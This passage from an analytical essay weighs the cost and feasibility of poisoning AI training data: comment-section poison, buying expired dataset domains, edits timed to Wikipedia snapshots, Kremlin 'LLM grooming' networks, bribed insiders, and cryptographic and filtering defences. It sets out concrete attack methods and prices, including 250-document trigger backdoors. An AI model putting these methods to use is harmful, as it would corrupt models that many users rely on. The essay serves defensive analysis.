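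Most of the assumptions behind these numbers favour the attacker. The estimate treats every comment section as open, but in a separate count only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments accepted posts from people without an account. It doesn't account for moderators or spam filters. It also starts from pages already in the archive, so it leaves out the chance that the crawler doesn't return after the attacker has posted. Other developers may filter differently.

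The figure of 250 also comes from longer documents full of gibberish, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In the researchers' test of this practice, random characters survived in only 1.2% of documents. At that rate, an attacker who relied on gibberish would have to try about 16 million pages and post some 545,000 comments.

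Ordinary claims survive rewriting better. A statement that one company is better than another survived in 65.3% of documents. But such claims had only a modest effect on the trained models. With poison at 0.001% of the training tokens, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the attacker's company 63.7% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the rates were 53.6% and 51.3%. By a rough calculation, 0.001% of the training tokens is 10,000 comments of 50 tokens each, and the attacker would have to post about 270,000 comments to get that many into the training data.

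Neither computation nor advertising money improved the attacker's chances. The researchers had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. They also checked more than a million advertising slots on archived pages and found no text adverts, because the adverts load only when a browser runs the page's scripts.

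### Buying the page

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that in the early 2020s an attacker could avoid most of this uncertainty by buying expired domains. Large image datasets were lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloaded the images separately, sometimes years after the list came out. By then some of the domains had expired, and anyone who bought them could serve different images.

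At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of 408 million images, for $60 a year. That is about 41,000 images, and far fewer are enough for an attack. In a simulation, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images that had suitable captions and left the captions unchanged. The trained model then misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also bought a few expired domains for each of ten datasets and recorded who requested the missing images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

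Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the site, which keep any vandalism present when a page is copied. The snapshot software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an attacker could predict to the minute when it would reach a given article and edit the page just before. Copying articles in random order, or holding back recent edits until moderators have seen them, would prevent this.

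Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a cryptographic hash of every image to defend against attackers who buy domains. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. Six of the ten datasets adopted the check, but three datasets released after the paper first appeared came without hashes. One reason may be that the check also rejects images that somebody has merely resized or compressed again, so honest users lose usable data. In LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues found 183 million images that had changed since the dataset's release, nearly half of the total. A strict check would have discarded all of them, although the researchers found no evidence of the attack in the wild.

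### Attempts to seed the web with propaganda

Pro-Kremlin publishers have put text on the web at a scale that no laboratory has tried. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported on Pravda, a network of about 150 sites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) puts their output at 3.6 million articles in a year. The American Sunlight Project, the campaign group that published *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, had already argued that the sites were so awkward for people to use that they must exist mainly for machines.

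Leaked files give more direct evidence of intent. *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes a plan that Russian influence operators called Project 2026. The Spanish version, Diario Financiero's *Archivos filtrados revelan el plan de Rusia para influir en la IA*, says the files come from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under Western sanctions. One document claims 200,000 web pages for Germany and sets a target of "training" six AI platforms a month. According to the Ukrainian version, Головне в Україні's *Російська вікі-війна намагається спотворити реальність, свідчать документи*, the reporters used domain records to confirm that 42 of the sites in the files had existed. A contractor's planning document may exaggerate, and it can't show that any model changed.

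A chatbot can repeat one of these articles because it found the page in a web search or because its developer trained it on the page. Only the second is poisoning. A developer can immediately block a site from search results, but removing something a model has learned takes further training.

### Evidence from chatbots that search

NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticising NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation. They repeatedly put 13 questions to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Of these, 5% supported a false claim and 8% linked to a Pravda site, usually with some warning.

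The links appeared almost only when a question was about an obscure story that mainstream outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues call such gaps data voids and think they explain the results better than deliberate manipulation does. The two explanations overlap, though, because someone trying to influence chatbots would do well to write about subjects that nobody else covers. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested only such topics. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between 5% and 70%.

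In the largest test, described in *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers to election questions from four AI search assistants around Latvia's parliamentary election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of the citations to such sources. Most came from openly Russian state media and institutions, typically on well-documented topics, so data voids can't be the main reason for them. The rate did not rise before the vote, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mostly blame the way the assistants choose sources. Chatbots also rarely cited the network in a smaller German test, doing so in only two of 30 queries even though it had published over 800,000 articles in German, according to volny.centrum.cz's *Miliony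 zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

### Evidence from training data

These tests can't show whether the propaganda affected training. That requires examining the training data or a model with search turned off.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, reports that Common Crawl held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. This is a tiny share of the archive, since a single release has around two billion pages, but it is 160 times the 250 documents that were enough for a gibberish backdoor. Brandizzi's *The Digital Poisoners* reports 21,998 contaminated documents in the high-quality part of Nemotron, a training set from NVIDIA, and 6,920 in the low-quality part. If this unreviewed count by one person is right, the quality filter did little to keep the material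 out.

DFRLab then gave Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of known articles and checked whether it could continue them. The model's training data end in December 2023, before the network wrote most of its articles, so the test had to use older propaganda. The model reproduced an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. It could not reproduce anything from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from one Doppelgänger site. Most pages from a Chinese network showed their text only when a browser ran a script, so the archive held those pages without their text. A model that can recite an article may still not repeat its claims when asked an ordinary question.

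The best evidence that propaganda changes a model's answers concerns newspapers rather than fake websites. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 3.1 million Chinese documents in one open training set, or 1.64%, matched text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They gave Llama-2-13b additional training on such text. After only 6,400 documents, it answered questions in Chinese about China's politics more favourably than the original model nearly 80% of the time. The extra training used this material in concentrated form, so the number is a poor guide to how many documents would be enough in a full training set. Messing, one of the researchers, reports that newer models complete phrases from state media substantially more often than the models in the paper did.

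We can't safely assume that the figure of 250 holds for any of these campaigns, because it comes from experiments with a made-up trigger word that honest text doesn't use. A propagandist's claim about the war in Ukraine has to compete with millions of honest articles. A data void is closer to the laboratory case, because the propagandist's pages may be the only ones on the subject.

### What a larger budget buys

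Suppose a lone attacker can spend $1,000, a company $1 million and a state $1 billion. Muhamed and colleagues priced their 76 GPU-hours of poison selection at $75 to $150, or about $1 to $2 an hour. At $2 an hour, the three budgets would buy 500, 500,000 and 500 million GPU-hours. The latest processors may cost more per hour.

The cost of a surrogate depends on its size. Training the model with 1.3 billion parameters in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* took four machines about nine hours. If each machine had the usual eight GPUs, that is 288 GPU-hours, or $580. Training compute grows with the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so the largest model in the 250-document experiment, with ten times the parameters and five times the tokens, would take about 14,400 GPU-hours. For the largest commercial models, the table uses an assumed round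 figure of $100 million per training run.

| Attack | GPU-hours | Cost | Smallest of the three budgets that covers it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write 250 documents of gibberish | Almost none | Under $1 | Lone attacker |
| Choose poison for a small fine-tuning set | 76 | $150 | Lone attacker |
| Train one surrogate with 1.3 billion parameters | 288 | $580 | Lone attacker |
| Train one surrogate with 13 billion parameters | 14,400 | $29,000 | Company |
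| Train 1,500 of these to choose poison | 22 million | $43 million | State |
| Train one surrogate the size of the largest commercial models | 50 million | $100 million | State |
| Train 1,500 of these to choose poison | 75 billion | $150 billion | None |

The last row is out of reach because of time as well as money. If one run occupies a large data centre for three months, 1,500 runs in a row would take 375 years. An attacker could try to learn from small models and test only ten candidates at full size, as Muhamed and colleagues did for fine-tuning. But ten runs would use up the whole billion, and nobody has shown that this works for pretraining. For the attack from the proofs that works on any deterministic learner, a trillion one-second training runs would cost about $560 million, and reaching the accuracy the attack needs could multiply that by almost a thousand.

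A state that could afford these searches would often have little reason to run them. Careful selection lets an attacker do more harm with the same number of poisoned documents, but at ten cents a comment, another 250 documents cost only $650, compared with $43 million for the search. Expensive optimisation makes sense only when something other than money limits the number of documents, such as a cap on what one source may contribute or the risk of detection.

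AI agents could make the search cheaper by replacing the people who run it. They could write thousands of varied comments, read about a victim's filters and try out different formats for the poison, which mattered a lot in the pretraining experiments with agent backdoors. But an agent still has to train a model to find out whether its idea worked. In the method used by Muhamed and colleagues, a scorer picks a shortlist of proposed sets for real trials. They prove that the best shortlisted set is worse than the best proposed set by at most the sum of two errors: the amount by which the scorer underrated the best proposed set, and the smallest amount by which it overrated any shortlisted set. If agents propose more sets but the number of trials stays the same, more overrated sets can displace better ones from the shortlist.

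### Buying people and keys

A large budget probably does more harm when the attacker spends it on access. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists the people who could plant a backdoor in a model: outsiders who contaminate its training data, the original developer, anyone who fine-tunes it or writes an add-on for it, and whoever controls the service that distributes it. The developer has the widest opportunities because it controls the training, the tests and the records of where everything came from.

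An employee with access to the training set can choose which examples to change, which in the theory helped an attacker far more than computation did. Reliable prices for bribes are hard to find, but even at an assumed $1 million, an insider would cost far less than the $43 million search and would also know the filters.

Signing training data makes such access more valuable, because an attacker who can't forge a signature may be able to steal a signing key, bribe someone who holds one, or sign up many times as an ordinary contributor. If each contributor may submit one document and a convincing false identity costs $100 (again an invented price), 250 documents cost $25,000. A company could also buy a firm that supplies training data, and a state can order its newspapers to print text it chooses.

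Matsuoka found no public record, up to August 2026, of an attack that went from a dormant implant to coordinated destruction by many AI agents, although several parts of such an attack, including compromised distribution, had occurred separately. This is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, since a successful insider would try not to leave a record.

### Why a longer key defeats a larger budget

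A definition based on polynomial time can't say whether $1 billion is enough to forge a signature. Cryptographers answer that question with concrete security, which states the best chance of success, p, that an attacker has after t steps of computation. For an attacker who guesses a secret key of k bits,

p = t/2ᵏ.

Suppose one dollar pays for 10¹⁸ guesses. A budget of $1 billion then pays for 10²⁷, almost enough to try every 90-bit key. The same attacker has one chance in 340 billion of guessing a 128-bit key. If the budget grows a thousandfold, to $1 trillion, the chance rises to one in 340 million. Making the key ten bits longer brings the chance back to about one in 340 billion, because it multiplies the number of possible keys by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

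The defender hardly notices the extra work of using a longer key. AES, the standard encryption method, scrambles each block of data in ten rounds with a 128-bit key and in 14 rounds with a 256-bit key, so the longer key adds about 40% to the user's work and makes guessing 2¹²⁸ times as hard. Common digital signatures need two extra key bits for each doubling of the attacker's work, because the best known attack is faster than guessing, but the attacker's work still grows much faster than the user's and eventually exceeds any budget. The same is true of the hashes that Carlini and colleagues recommended.

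These figures assume that nobody finds a better attack. A large quantum computer would break the signatures most widely used today, and users would have to switch to newer kinds.

### Looking for the same setting in other defences

A cryptographic key works this way because a partly correct guess doesn't help the attacker. An attacker who guesses all but one bit of a 128-bit key still can't forge a signature. The effect of poisoned data is cumulative, as each extra document can move the model a little further. This makes it hard to find a setting comparable to key length in defences that don't check where the data came from.

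With partition voting, the owner can withstand more poison by splitting the training data into more parts. But withstanding a thousand times as much poison requires about a thousand times as many parts, and accuracy usually collapses long before that.

Filters look more promising, but they also remove honest data. If each new filter stopped half of the remaining poison independently of the others, ten filters would cut it by a factor of 1,024, the same factor by which ten extra bits of key increase the work of a brute-force search. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, 5.5% of pages with poisoned comments and 7.2% of pages with natural comments passed the filters. Three independent sets of such filters would reduce the poisoned pages to 0.017% and the honest ones to 0.037%, leaving almost no data to train on. A real attacker can also test its text against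 public filters in advance.

If the developer keeps its pipeline secret, the attacker has to guess what data it will collect. If the developer secretly uses one page in ten, the attacker needs ten times as many comments, so the attacker's work grows only by the same factor as the developer's data shrinks. The secret is also much harder to replace than a cryptographic key, because many employees know it and it describes months of work.

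For some learners, the amount of clean data works like key length in cryptography. Adding more makes the general attack from the proofs require exponentially more computation, because failures become too rare to simulate. But the attacker may have a shortcut, and the simplest attacks on overall error only repeat one mislabelled input, so limiting computation doesn't stop them. Apart from authentication, no defence covered here has a setting that reliably increases every attacker's work much faster than the defender's, though nobody has proved that one can't exist.

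The table shows what happens if an attacker's budget grows a thousandfold while the price of placing a document stays the same. Assuming a constant price favors the attacker because large numbers of comments are easier to notice.

| Defence | What the extra money buys | Effect on the defence | What the defender needs to keep up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certificates from partition voting | Up to 1,000 times as many poisoned documents; extra computation has no effect | Still valid up to the stated number, but 250,000 documents far exceed a certificate for 250 | About 1,000 times as many parts |
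| Signatures, if the attacker has no key | 1,000 times as many guesses | Almost none; the chance of guessing a 128-bit key rises from one in 340 billion to one in 340 million | About ten more bits of security |
| Signatures, if keys or insiders are for sale | More identities, stolen keys or bribed employees | Can fail completely | Caps per contributor and better checks on who holds a key |
| Filtering | Up to 1,000 times as many attempts | The same share gets through, so 250 surviving documents become 250,000 | Filters that stop 99.9% of what now gets through without losing much honest data |
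| Secrecy about the pipeline | The secret itself, or enough attempts to do without it | Can end with one leak | A new pipeline that the attacker doesn't know |
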